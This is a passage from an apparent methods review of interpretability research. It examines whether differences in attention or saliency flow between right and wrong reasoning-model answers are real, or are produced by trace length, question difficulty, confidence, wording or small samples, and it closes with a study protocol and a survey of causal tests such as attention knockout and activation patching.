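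Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, but it requires more runs as the number of heads grows. To detect a gap of half a standard deviation in one of 1,024 heads, a study would need about 190 correct and 190 incorrect runs, compared with 63 of each for a single planned test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends publishing uncorrected estimates next to corrected intervals so that readers can see how much the selection matters.

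When right and wrong runs share questions, the researcher can also randomly reassign the labels "right" and "wrong" among the runs on each question, record the largest gap in any layer, and repeat this a few thousand times. A real gap should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. This test accounts for the number of layers and the similarity between neighbouring layers, which Bonferroni correction ignores.

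Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help when something irrelevant affects most heads at once. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, 94 of 96 heads passed the correction, so passing it was not informative about any particular head. Saha Roy applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method at points in ordinary prose where the model wasn't choosing a code, and 591 of the 1,600 heads still had a significant effect. Subtracting each head's effect at these neutral points from its effect at real choices solved the problem, since no head passed when Saha Roy tested half of the neutral points against the other half. A study of right and wrong answers could build a similar baseline by comparing long right answers with short ones and seeing which heads differ.

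## Could the length of the answer produce the difference?

Length could produce part of the difference, and perhaps all of it if the difference is small. Reasoning models usually write more when they get a question wrong than when they get the same question right. A token near the end of a long trace divides its attention among more earlier text, so the question's share shrinks even if the model treats the question exactly as before. However, some of the reported patterns don't fit this explanation, and the failure may itself cause the extra length.

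### How much longer are wrong answers?

The best evidence compares answers to the same problem. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and kept only the problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Wrong answers were on average 5,541 tokens longer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer in the 7-billion one. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this gap, because each problem contributed both kinds of answer.

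A limit on output length may explain some of it. The paper's evaluation limit is 16,000 tokens, and a run that reaches it before answering counts as wrong, which adds wrong answers of the maximum length. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, across many models and six mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Answers close to the limit were almost always wrong, but among answers that finished normally, longer ones were also wrong more often, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. That comparison mixes easy and hard questions, so it doesn't isolate length as well as the comparison of answers to the same problem.

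The size of the gap varies a lot between tasks. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, measured average lengths for two models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Benchmark | Right answers | Wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 667 tokens | 842 tokens | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | 2.2 |
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | 2.2 |
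| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | 2.5 |

These averages also pool different questions. The limit here was only about 8,000 tokens, so many of the wrong MATH answers probably hit it. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found a similar range on four benchmarks in *U-Space*, with the median wrong trace 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

Very short answers can be less accurate too. Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length and found that R1-Distill was most accurate on the second-shortest answers for MATH and the fourth-shortest for GSM8K. Accuracy was lower for both shorter and longer answers.

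### What a longer trace does to a flow score

If a token gives a segment of $n$ tokens a total share $m$ of its attention, the segment's mean score is $m/n$. Suppose the question has 100 tokens, and a token just after the trace attends evenly to everything before it. If the trace has 4,000 tokens, each question token gets 1/4,100 of the attention. If the trace has 10,000 tokens, each gets 1/10,100, so the question's mean score is 59 percent lower even though attention is spread evenly in both cases. The difference between these two trace lengths is close to the one in *ShorterBetter*.

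The flow from the question into the trace falls by less, because early trace tokens have little else to attend to. The $t$-th trace token gives each question token $1/(100+t)$, and averaging this over a trace of $T$ tokens gives roughly

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{100+T}{100}\right).$$

The table compares four scores under even attention.

| Score | 4,000-token trace | 10,000-token trace | Change |
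|---|---|---|---|
| Question to final answer, mean per token | 0.024% | 0.010% | −59% |
| Question to trace, mean per token | 0.093% | 0.046% | −50% |
| Trace to final answer, mean per token | 0.024% | 0.010% | −59% |
| Trace to final answer, total | 97.6% | 99.0% | +1% |

A researcher comparing means would conclude that the final answer drew less on the trace in the longer run, while one comparing totals would conclude that it drew slightly more. The same arithmetic applies to normalised saliency, since its rows also sum to 1. Switching to totals doesn't help for the question, because it has 100 tokens in both runs and its total share falls by 59 percent, just as its mean does.

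Real heads don't attend evenly, and a head that picks out the question loses less. If a head gives each question token $w$ times the weight of a trace token, a question of $q$ tokens receives the share

$$m = \frac{wq}{wq + T}.$$

For $w = 10$, the share falls from 20 to 9 percent when the trace grows from 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, a relative drop of 55 percent. For $w = 100$, it falls from 71 to 50 percent, a relative drop of 30 percent. Dilution is therefore weakest in the heads that attend most strongly to the question, but a longer trace never raises the share.

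Even a modest difference in length could produce attention gaps as large as those reported in the literature. Hao and colleagues found that the question's share of attention in the middle layers was about 6 percent lower in wrong GSM8K runs than in right ones. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, lengthening the trace from 667 to 842 tokens would lower the question's average share by 13 percent, and that is the smallest length difference in Su and colleagues' table. The two studies used different models, so this doesn't prove that length caused the gap.

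The comparison by Xu and colleagues may have the same problem. Their right and wrong traces share a prompt, so the question length is fixed, but the trace length can vary, and they report neither trace lengths nor any adjustment for them. Dilution could partly explain the weak link between wrong traces and the question.

In the earlier comparison by Yuan and colleagues, length may have narrowed the measured gap between correct and wrong answers instead of creating it. The wrong answers probably came more often than the correct ones from an instruction that tends to produce very short traces. A short trace should raise the mean flow from the question, yet the wrong answers still had the lower mean.

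*METER* avoids this confound because its model chose an option without writing a trace. Differences in question length could still have affected the scores.

### Shorter steps and longer traces

A step's self-intensity, the measure behind Shallow Lock-in, is higher for shorter steps, as an earlier section showed, but tends to fall as the trace gets longer. If attention is spread evenly, a step that follows $k$ earlier tokens has a self-intensity of about $1/(2k)$, because each of its tokens can attend, on average, to only about half the step. For a 20-token step, this is roughly 0.00026 after 2,000 tokens and 0.00010 after 5,000.

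Xu and colleagues found higher self-intensity in the shallow layers of wrong traces, so extra trace length alone is an unlikely explanation. Either the wrong traces had shorter steps, or their tokens attended more locally. Reporting the average number of tokens per step would largely settle which.

### How well does length predict errors by itself?

Longer answers to open-ended math problems are much more likely to be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from eight model configurations on five benchmarks. On MATH-500, using length alone to identify wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training, so the effect isn't limited to reasoning models.

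Given these figures, any flow score might separate correct from incorrect answers through length alone. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, and if attention is spread evenly, the question's score falls steadily as the trace grows. If the questions were equally long, this score would rank the answers exactly as length does. It would then have the same AUROC as length, up to 0.929, while containing no information about the reasoning beyond the number of tokens.

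Longer answers contain more hedging words, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", so a count of these words can reflect length rather than the model's doubt. The count gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead left an AUROC of 0.611, so how much of the signal survives depends on the correction.

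Length predicts errors less well on multiple-choice questions, where its AUROC ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. It also transferred poorly to benchmarks other than MATH-500, where its AUROC dropped by 0.079 to 0.220 across all eight configurations. Althoubi recommends that anyone proposing a new signal report a length-only baseline next to it, or remove the effect of length.

Short factual answers show the same problem in a milder form. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ways of detecting false answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions. The length of a single answer gave an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Averaging the length of several sampled answers raised this to 0.721 and 0.713. Eigenscore, a much more elaborate method that compares the model's internal states across samples, reached 0.747 and 0.694. Its scores correlated with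 length at 0.83 and 0.89.

The grading method can also create a link between length and error. When *The Illusion of Progress* graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, those longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the pass mark, whether or not they were accurate. Most of the mathematics studies avoid this bias by comparing final answers exactly, but the grading program can still fail to extract a result from a long answer.

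### A comparison that controls for length

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, show how a control for length works in practice. They gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but when X was false, the models often said no. The models seemed to check whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it.

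For up to 500 false claims per model, the researchers measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. This share was higher for wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine. So in this task, the models attended more to part of the question when they failed, which makes sense if their mistake was to fact-check the claim.

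Claim length could have produced this result, because the score adds up attention over the claim's tokens. Suppose the claim appears twice, the rest of the prompt has 80 tokens, and the model attends evenly to every token. A ten-token claim then gets 20/100 of the attention, or 20 percent, and a 15-token claim gets 30/110, or 27 percent. Taking the mean per token would only reverse the bias, giving the shorter claim 1.0 percent and the longer one 0.9 percent.

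Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted a regression for each model:

$$\text{attention share} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{wrong} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{claim length}.$$

Here "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $\beta_1$ estimates the gap between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. It stayed positive in all ten models and significant in the same nine, all but Llama 3.2 3B, which had almost no raw gap. Comparing the raw gaps with $\beta_1$ shows how much length contributed. The table covers the four Qwen models, whose gaps are large enough that rounding hardly affects the comparison.

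| Model | Right | Wrong | Raw gap (points) | Gap at equal length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 3.3 | 2.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5% | 5.7% | 2.2 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 1.7 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 1.3 | 1.22 |

Claim length accounts for about 30 percent of the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and 6 to 13 percent in the other three. Most of the gap remains in all four models, but reporting only the raw gap would have overstated the finding.

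Length was easy to control for here because the researchers measured attention before the model had written anything, so the only length that varied was the claim's. A study of reasoning traces would also have to control for the length of the trace, which differs far more between right and wrong answers than claim length does.

A difference in attention that survives the control doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Nguyen and Salim tested whether it does by weakening attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59 to 71 percent, while its accuracy at recognising the claims as false fell only from 83 to 80 percent. None of the other nine models improved clearly, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse.

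### Adjusting for the length of a trace

A straight-line adjustment like the one for claim length would fit reasoning traces badly. Under even attention, lengthening a trace from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lowers the question's mean score about 40 times as much as lengthening it from 9,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms of both the score and the total length turns the relation under even attention into a straight line with a slope of −1. A flatter slope indicates heads that keep attending to the question as the trace grows.

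The choice of length correction can affect the result in real data too. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared how the internal states of reasoning models and ordinary models change as they write. It tried several corrections, including logarithms, inverse square roots and matching within bands of similar length. On programming problems, a difference between the two kinds of model remained after correction, but for one of two measures, its estimated strength depended on the correction used.

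Correctness and length also belong in the same regression. Removing the effect of length from the flow score before comparing right and wrong answers understates the gap, because it attributes to length any variation that length shares with correctness. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) studies features of the written trace using one regression that includes correctness, the logarithm of length, the model and the question. With these controls, right traces contained fewer hedging words per 1,000 characters than wrong ones on one of its two tasks, so length doesn't always fully explain the difference in hedging.

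Matching is easier to understand than regression, since it compares right and wrong answers of about the same length. But few pairs may qualify. If wrong answers to a problem are typically more than 5,000 tokens longer, the matched pairs will consist of unusually long right answers and unusually short wrong ones. Those wrong answers may not resemble the failures the researcher wanted to explain.

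### What length can't explain

Dilution lowers the question's share of attention in every layer. If attention were spread evenly, the share would fall equally at every depth. In a real model, the size of the drop would vary because some layers contain more heads that pick out the question. Dilution alone therefore cannot explain a pattern in which wrong runs attend less to a segment in early layers and more in late ones.

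*Knowing but Not Correcting* reported that a model's attention scores for false claims it accepted were lower in early layers, and higher in late layers, than for false claims it corrected. Adjusting for prompt length multiplies the accepted-to-corrected ratio by the same factor in both sets of layers, so the late ratio remains about 3.6 times the early one. Prompt length alone therefore cannot explain the pattern, though the task instructions in the failed prompts could still be responsible in some other way.

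The layer curves from Xu and colleagues are weaker evidence against length as the explanation, because shorter steps alone can make self-intensity start higher and fall faster. Step length alone would be a much less convincing explanation if the curves for correct and incorrect traces crossed.

### Length as a symptom

A model that makes too little use of the question may write a longer answer as a result. In the baker problem, it might leave out the burnt rolls, get an odd result, start again and write another thousand tokens before answering 40 dollars. The weak flow from the question would then cause the extra length, so adjusting for length would remove part of the effect the researcher was looking for.

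Su and colleagues suspect that length can also cause errors, since a model that continues after reaching the right answer has more chances to switch to a wrong one. Finished traces don't show whether the error or the extra length came first, so neither the raw gap nor the gap adjusted for length is automatically the right estimate. Braun and colleagues report results for their measure of uncertainty both with and without a length control, and studies of information flow could do the same. For someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust, length is a good enough signal, and a flow score is worth computing only if it adds information that length doesn't provide.

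Researchers who want to diagnose failures can partly avoid the choice by comparing runs at the same position. Token 1,000 of a right trace and token 1,000 of a wrong trace on the same question have the same amount of text before them, so dilution can't make their attention to the question differ. The comparison also comes before most of the extra length, so it doesn't adjust away a symptom of the failure. However, it leaves out traces that end before token 1,000.

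Flow into the final answer needs a different check, because the answer comes at a different position in each run. A researcher could lengthen a correct trace with text that adds no information, as Braun and colleagues did to test their uncertainty score, and measure how much the flow score falls. If padding correct traces to the length of a typical incorrect one reproduced most of the gap in flow scores between the two groups, a reasoning failure could explain little of that gap.

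## Could difficulty, confidence or small samples produce the difference?

Difficulty, confidence and small samples could each produce the difference, and most published comparisons don't rule them out. Correct answers come more often from easy questions. The model may also be more confident in its correct answers, and they contain different words from its incorrect ones. Any of these differences can shift a flow score even if the model uses the question equally well in both cases. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty, and normalising saliency removes the most direct effect of confidence, but the effect of wording is harder to remove.

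### Easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions once each. The flow from question to trace is 0.30 on every easy question and 0.20 on every hard one, whether or not the answer is right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Flow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Hard questions | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Average flow | 0.28 | 0.21 | |

Pooling the 200 answers gives a clear gap and an AUROC of 0.85 because the score separates easy questions from hard ones. Among the easy questions alone, or the hard ones alone, the score predicts which answers are correct no better than guessing. The pooled result therefore doesn't show that the model fails when it draws too little on the question.

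*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of token-level certainty, which is how strongly a model favours its leading candidates for the next token. The tests used five reasoning models with mathematics and science questions. In all 20 combinations of measure and model, certainty was better at identifying questions the model usually gets right than at identifying the right answers to a given question. In GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

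Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question can considerably shrink the measured difference between them. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) measured the effective rank of Qwen2.5-7B's internal states, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. With groups matched only in size, the effective rank was 2.01 to 2.22 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. With one right and one wrong answer taken from each question, the ratio fell to between 1.52 and 1.60, so differences between questions accounted for about half of the excess.

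Pooling answers to different questions can exaggerate or create a gap between correct and incorrect answers, but it can also hide a real one. Sharma and colleagues also tested HARP, which detects false answers using the model's last layer. When they compared only answers to the same question, HARP's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68 on one set of questions but rose from 0.80 to 0.83 on another.

The remedy is to sample several answers to each question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. If $\bar F_q^{\text{right}}$ and $\bar F_q^{\text{wrong}}$ are the average flow scores for question $q$, the within-question gap over $Q$ questions is

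$$\Delta = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar F_q^{\text{right}} - \bar F_q^{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

In the example above, repeated sampling would give a gap of zero. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar measure of how well confidence scores rank answers. It pairs each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the right one has the higher score.

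Zhou and colleagues count each question equally, while *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) weights each by its number of right–wrong pairs. A question with four right and four wrong answers has 16 pairs, and one with one right and seven wrong answers has seven, so the second method gives more weight to questions of medium difficulty. Some signals still distinguish right from wrong answers well when difficulty is held constant. The confidence that models stated in words, for example, had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models.

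Among the flow studies, Xu and colleagues used identical prompts for right and wrong traces, as did Li and colleagues in their test of rationale drift. Most of the others either compared answers to different questions or did not report whether the questions were the same.

### How confidence enters the gradient

Saliency depends on how sure the model is of its next token. Let $p_k$ be the probability of candidate token $k$, and $z_k$ its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If $y$ is the target token, the loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$, and its gradient with respect to the logits is

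$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y).$$

The other candidates' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$. Writing $c_k = p_k/(1-p_y)$ for candidate $k$'s share of that remainder, the chain rule gives

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = -(1-p_y)\;A_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A_{ij}} - \sum_{k\neq y} c_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A_{ij}}\right).$$

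The bracket measures how much the attention weight affects the target's lead over its competitors. Saliency multiplies this effect by $1-p_y$, which is 0.20 when the model gives the target a probability of 0.80 and 0.01 when it gives 0.99. Saliency would therefore differ by a factor of 20 between two runs with these probabilities, even if attention affected the lead equally in both.

Yuan and colleagues' score includes this factor in full, because they average unnormalised saliency from a loss at the answer step. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones. If the model was surer of its right answers, the factor lowered their scores and hid part of the gap. Confidence could explain the gap only if the model was surer of its wrong answers at that step, and the paper doesn't report the probabilities.

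Evidence is mixed on whether models are more confident in their right answers. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that stated confidence was about 5 points higher for right answers, even after adjusting for the strength of the evidence in each case. But stated confidence is not the probability in the formula. Zhou and colleagues measured token probabilities, averaging the logarithm of the top candidate's probability over each response. In four of their five models, this average was near or below chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

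At the answer step, the model may be nearly certain of its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. After writing "10 × 4 = 40", it will almost always continue "the answer is" with 40. Near certainty, small differences in probability have large effects on saliency, which is ten times as high at 0.99 as at 0.999. If 49 of 50 right answers have a probability of 0.999, one has 0.5, and the runs are otherwise alike, that one run would supply 91 percent of the group's average saliency.

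The same factor could explain why Fan and colleagues, who didn't normalise their scores, found more saliency from the soft prompt in wrong answers. If the model was less sure of the tokens late in a wrong trace, saliency from everything before them, including the soft prompt, would rise. They could have tested this by checking whether saliency from the question rose by the same proportion.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising each row. Every entry in a row contains the same factor, so it cancels unless the row's total is almost zero. Normalising does not remove any real effect of confidence on attention. A model with low confidence might attend to more of the earlier text, for instance, which would change both normalised saliency and raw attention.

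The drawback of normalisation is that it makes every token count equally, however predictable it was. Zhou and colleagues found that models predict the later pieces of a word more confidently than the first. A piece that merely completes a word would otherwise add little to the score, but normalisation makes it count as much as the division sign where the error occurred in the baker's incorrect run. To remove the confidence factor but keep the differences in scale between tokens, a researcher can replace the loss with the target's lead over its competitors.

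Scores meant to detect errors often track confidence instead. Across 16 models, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that the scores of several detection methods followed the consistency of a model's answers more closely than the correctness of those answers. One way to check a flow score for this is to compare its values on high-confidence and low-confidence correct answers. If they differ as much as the values for correct and incorrect answers do, the score probably reflects confidence.

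### Different words attend differently

Even if two answers have the same difficulty and confidence, they contain different words, and what a token attends to depends partly on what the token is. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, examined a simple case. The study used 300 queries about finance, medicine and transport, and added either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each. One query asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. (The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.)

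In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the right answer gave 60 to 65 percent of its attention to key words in the query, compared with 42 to 46 percent for the wrong answer, averaged over heads and layers. The difference was significant in most layers of each model after correcting for the number of layers.

The models didn't choose either answer, so the attention gap doesn't show that models fail when they neglect the key facts. The key words for the car-wash query are "wash" and "car", and "drive" may attend to "car" because the two words often occur together. Marín reports the gap as an observation and declines to treat it as a cause. A model's response to the wrong answer might reflect a detected error or merely the effect of the supplied token. Adding an unrelated token of similar frequency would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include that control.

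Marín also tried activation patching, copying the internal state at one layer from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one. In the two models where the test worked properly, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B, patching no group of layers consistently restored the right answer. The cause could be spread over many layers or be in one place that this test can't detect.

Once two runs diverge, their generated traces can differ at every token. Zhou and colleagues found that models predict digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation with more confidence than ordinary words. A trace with more calculation would therefore tend to have lower unnormalised saliency per token, whatever the quality of its reasoning. Two runs on the same question may differ in saliency just because they used different methods.

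A researcher can control for part of this by inserting the same sentence, such as "Here is the next step", into both traces and measuring attention from its words. Any gap in attention then can't come from differences in the measured words, though the earlier text still differs.

### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

With 50 answers in each group, as in two of the early studies, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{1/50+1/50} = 0.2$ standard deviations, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±0.39. If such a study measured a gap of 0.3, the true gap could plausibly lie between −0.09 and 0.69. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 770 answers in each group.

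Testing many layers produces false positives, just as testing many heads does. Yuan and colleagues plotted three flows for Qwen-14B, which has 40 layers. Testing each flow in each layer would give 120 results, and about six would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so these false positives would tend to occur together and could look like a meaningful band of layers. Looking for the layers where two plotted curves separate carries the same risk.

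Larger samples don't correct a biased comparison. Hao and colleagues tested attention at each of the first 32 output tokens and found far more significant differences than the one or two per measure expected by chance. But their right and wrong runs came from different questions, which may have differed in difficulty, and more runs of the same kind would make such a difference look even more significant.

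Sampling many answers to a few questions does little to reduce the uncertainty, which depends mostly on the number of questions. Twenty answers to each of five questions make 100 answers, but if one question has an unusual gap between correct and incorrect answers, all 20 of its answers will reflect that gap.

### Same-prompt pairs in practice

*VAttnPO*, the study of models that answer questions about images, handles most of these problems well. It began with 10,199 responses to 1,485 prompts, about seven per prompt. Only 732 prompts (49 percent) had both right and wrong responses. The researchers drew 200 of these prompts at random, which gave them 771 right responses and 658 wrong ones. For each prompt, they averaged the right and wrong responses separately and took the difference, then weighted all prompts equally.

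They computed the confidence intervals with a bootstrap, drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to a prompt together, and recalculating the gap. Repeating this 2,000 times showed how much the result depended on which prompts were in the sample.

The number of usable prompts depends heavily on the model. When the researchers sampled eight new responses to each of the 200 prompts, 198 prompts had both correct and incorrect responses in Qwen3-VL-8B, 173 in InternVL3-8B and only 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The intervals included zero for six of the seven layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five of the seven in InternVL3-8B, where the largest gap was less than half the size of Qwen3-VL-8B's. An interval can include zero because there are too few prompts or because the gap is small.

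If a model's accuracy on a question is $a$ and the researcher samples $k$ answers, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is $1 - a^k - (1-a)^k$.

| Accuracy on the question | With 8 answers | With 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |

More samples help, but questions that the model always gets wrong never qualify, because they have no correct responses to compare with the incorrect ones. If a model left out the burnt rolls every time, the study would exclude the baker problem, even though such a consistent failure might be the most important one to explain.

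*VAttnPO* has two other controls worth copying. One is that its score rescales the attention weights within the image to sum to 1, so it measures how attention is divided within the image, not how much the image receives overall. A longer response can dilute the total, but doesn't by itself change the division. In the baker problem, the equivalent would be the share of attention to the question that goes to "Twelve of them burn".

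The researchers also shuffled the image regions in the reference pattern for the correct answer. This nearly eliminated the gap between right and wrong responses, so the gap depends on where in the image the model attends.

Wording may still contribute to the gap. The reference pattern comes from the model writing the correct option, and right responses normally end by stating that option. This shared text alone should produce some similarity near the end, and the gap was largest at the final token. But right responses were also closer to the reference at every earlier stage, which the shared option can't easily explain.

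In a further test, the researchers masked the tokens that attended most to the important regions of the image. This lowered the probability of the model's answer more than masking other tokens from similar positions did. The drop occurred for both right and wrong responses, so it suggests that these tokens influence answers but does not show why some answers are wrong. *VAttnPO* therefore treats attention as neither a causal explanation nor a guarantee of correctness.

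### A protocol for a sound comparison

These controls fit into a single study. The numbers below suit a reasoning model whose traces usually run to several thousand tokens.

1. Before looking at any scores, choose one flow, such as question to trace, one way of computing it, and at most three bands of layers.
2. Sample 32 answers to each question with the same prompt and settings. Set a length limit that few runs reach, analyse the runs that reach it separately, and check some of the grading by hand.
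3. Keep the questions with at least two right and two wrong answers, and report how many drop out. About 200 questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 0.2 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the gaps for individual questions.
4. Measure the flow at the same positions in every run, for example in the ten tokens that start at positions 500, 1,000 and 2,000, so that trace length can't dilute one group more than the other. Exclude attention sinks and normalise each row.
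5. Calculate the gap within each question, average over questions, and bootstrap by question. Report the interval and the within-question AUROC for every band, including bands that show nothing.
6. Compare sure with unsure right answers to test for confidence, and repeat the measurement on an identical sentence inserted into every trace to test for wording. Then shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" within each question to see how large a gap chance produces.
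7. Repeat the analysis without changes on new questions and at least one other model.

The scoring is computationally feasible even with saliency. Two hundred questions with 32 answers each make 6,400 runs, and scoring 30 tokens per run requires at most 192,000 backward passes. Scoring every token, as Xu and colleagues do, would require that many for about six traces of the maximum length in their study.

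## Does the flow pattern cause the wrong answer?

No study has yet shown that the flow pattern causes the wrong answer. Researchers can block a route inside a model, copy information from one run into another, or strengthen attention to the question, and each can change the answer. Some interventions correct a fair number of wrong answers. But an intervention can work even if the diagnosis behind it is mistaken, and many change the flow by far more than the natural difference between right and wrong runs.

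### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of each word's importance and found that the two often didn't correlate. They also found that very different weights could leave a prediction nearly unchanged. Suppose a model classifies the phrase "brilliant and moving performances" as positive and attends mostly to "brilliant". If it would produce the same classification while attending to "performances", the weight on "brilliant" doesn't explain the classification. This can easily happen because the state at one word often contains information from its neighbours.

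Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had set each weight freely instead of computing it from the model's parameters, so the trained model might never produce the alternatives. The alternatives also performed less reliably than the learned weights, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). Wiegreffe and Pinter added that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Attention might give one plausible account of a prediction without giving the only one, which is not enough to establish what caused an error.

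The 2019 dispute doesn't settle the matter for current models, because Jain and Wallace used simple recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time (noted in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, 2023). One result from that period favours saliency over raw attention. Serrano and Smith removed words from the input in order of supposed importance and observed how soon the model's decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone (recounted in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, 2021).

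Recent work on language models gives more reason to distrust raw attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 percent when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.6 percent either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. Only one kind changed the model's behaviour, and it ranked third for attention received. The comparison covered only 36 matched cases and one layer, so it is weak evidence by itself.

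### Blocking routes in an analogy

Attention knockout tests whether a model's output depends on information passing directly from one position to another. The researcher sets the attention weight between the two positions to zero, rescales the other weights in the row so they still sum to one, and checks whether the output changes. Information blocked in one layer can often get through in the next, so researchers usually block the connection in several neighbouring layers at once.

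*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied this to prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the right answer is George Orwell. The study kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and couldn't guess the answer without the first pair. From these it took 500 that the model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

In Qwen2.5-14B, stopping the last token from attending to "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers had a large effect on both right and wrong answers. Blocking attention to "as" in the early and middle layers strongly affected the wrong answers in particular.

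Lee and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy for right answers, but for wrong answers they counted any change in the text, which is easier to produce. The model was probably also less sure of its wrong answers. But neither difference explains why blocking "as" changed many wrong answers and blocking "Persuasion" changed few, so "as" does seem to play a part in the failures.

To find out what part, they used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one place or run into another. They suspected that the relation "author of" was present at "Jane Austen" but didn't reach "as", which should pass it on. They first replaced the opening pair in each failed analogy with a pair from a successful one, such as another book and its author. This corrected 32 to 38 percent of the failures in three models. In the remaining failures, they copied the state at the second entity ("Jane Austen")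 into the position of "as", which corrected 26 to 38 percent of those.

This comes closer than most studies to testing whether missing information causes an error. But the patching gains are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues tried every pairing of source and target layers and reported the best one, out of 1,600 in the 40-layer Llama-2 13B. The copied state also contains everything the model has computed about Jane Austen, not just the relation. Patching in the state of an unrelated author's name would help show which part mattered.

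### A right answer from a wrong trace

A model can fail a problem it is able to solve. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran each GSM8K question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt that told the model to give only the final number. They copied the hidden state of a single token from the reasoning run into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

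Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6 percent of the questions correctly with reasoning and 8.7 percent without. With patching, at least one copied state produced the right answer for 99.5 percent of the questions, including 205 of the 211 that the model had failed with reasoning.

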